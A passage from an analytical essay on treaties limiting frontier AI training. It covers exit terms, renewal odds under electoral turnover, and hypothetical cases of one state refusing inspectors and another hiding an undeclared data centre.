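Scher and colleagues consider the domestic side in places, noting that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property if it paid compensation. They also describe a route that starts with joint declarations and hotlines, moves to notices of large training runs, and ends with binding limits. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles an early stage. Governments could reach every stage before the binding limits without new laws, so domestic approval would become a serious test only at the last stage.

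### How the agreement would end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the exit terms of eight arms control and environmental arrangements and finds that none set out when its goal would count as reached and its rules could lapse. Finke proposes limiting training for five years, during which a new organisation would suggest conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

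The conditions for ending the limit are hard to write. A fixed end date is easy to check, but companies could spend the last year preparing to restart on the day the limit expired. If the limit lasted until AI accidents became rare, anyone who wanted to keep it would have a reason to cause accidents. A panel of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might see its verdict as a loss of sovereignty. Finke prioritizes accuracy over sovereignty, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

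Finke would also let a government leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. That period is based on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far, which took about four months, and is meant to give a signatory time to react if an outsider began to catch up. The superintelligence draft has no end date and requires 12 months' notice. Under that draft, a departing state would also have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and would remain open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Those terms would make a state's promise very durable but harder to get approved.

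Elections could end either agreement early. Any five-year period includes at least one American presidential inauguration and two elections to the House of Representatives. A president who gave notice on inauguration day, 20 January, could leave Finke's agreement on 20 May. A hostile majority in either house could not withdraw the country, but it could refuse to pay for the inspectors. In a parliamentary system, a government that loses its majority usually loses office too, and its successor can give notice, as Canada's Conservatives did with Kyoto. China has no such elections, but its leaders could withdraw as quickly as they joined.

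Every EU member state would also hold at least one parliamentary election during the five years. No single election could take the whole bloc out of an agreement, but any of them could affect its renewal. Finke assumes that the signatories are the NATO countries and China, 33 states in all. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing to renew, independent of the others. If all must agree, the chance of renewal is only 51 per cent. If the 23 NATO countries that belong to the EU took part as one signatory, with the same 2 per cent chance of refusal, there would be 11 signatories and the chance would rise to 80 per cent. This works only if the EU decides by majority, since under unanimity each of its governments could still refuse. Finke proposes naming a smaller group whose agreement would be enough.

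An agreement's length also affects who has to persuade whom. When a five-year agreement expires, the governments that want to keep it must persuade the others to renew it, and any veto holder who dislikes it can help end it by refusing. If the agreement has no end date, the same refusal would leave it in place. A party with many veto holders would therefore find an open-ended agreement easier to keep, provided its president or cabinet could not withdraw alone.

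### One refusal and one hidden site

Suppose that negotiators for a unitary state and for a bloc of ten states both accept challenge inspections anywhere within 24 hours. The bloc has 100 large data centres. One member state runs one of them, with 1,000 H100-equivalents, for its intelligence service and refuses to admit foreign inspectors there.

The outcome depends on the kind of agreement. If it is a mixed agreement, M can delay at least the inspection rules for all ten by withholding its ratification. If the bloc can join by majority, M may lose the vote and still refuse to admit inspectors. The bloc would then be in breach, and under international law it could not use its internal rules as an excuse. It could sue M in the bloc's court, but M would argue that national security is a matter for each state, and such cases often take more than a year. This would be involuntary defection, because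 the bloc's negotiator meant to keep the promise.

B would know about the problem, probably before it had given up anything. It would also know that M could break the training limit at its site in 12 days, and that 99 open sites would not make up for a closed one. B could demand the same exemption for a site of its own, but then each side would have one place where it could train a forbidden model. It would be better for M to keep no more than 100 chips at the site, which would lengthen a banned run to 117 days. If M trusted the bloc's own inspectors more than B's, they could count the chips, as Euratom's inspectors count nuclear material. The other nine states could also refuse to send new chips to M until it agreed.

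Now suppose that M gives way and every site in A is open. B's leader signs, ratifies within a week and registers 100 data centres, but leaves out another with 10,000 chips, so B appears to comply fully. A stops its large training runs, while B can complete a forbidden one there in 28 hours. If A's intelligence services had a 10 per cent chance of finding the site in any one year, they would have a 41 per cent chance of finding it within five years. By the time they found it, the forbidden model would probably have existed for a long time.

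Suspicion alone might not get inspectors into the site. Under the superintelligence draft, a challenge inspection needs the consent of every council member, and nothing in the text excludes the country under suspicion. If B had a seat, it could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this article, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it, and the suspected state has no vote. Negotiators could copy that rule, though Washington and Beijing would both find it hard to accept.

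M's open refusal did less damage than B's secret, because A's partner could adjust its own promises in time. But B could not be sure that M was hiding only ordinary intelligence work, and a government that wanted to run a forbidden project might claim national security to hide it. It may also be unclear who is to blame in B. If the army had hidden the site from the leader, B would have been less unitary than it looked, and outsiders could not tell its honest apology from a lie.

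The two parties could also swap tactics. B could refuse inspectors openly, as Russia did in 2022, and M could vote for the agreement and then hide a site. Hiding a site would probably be harder for M than for B if the bloc had a common register of chip sales, because nine other governments could see what M had bought.
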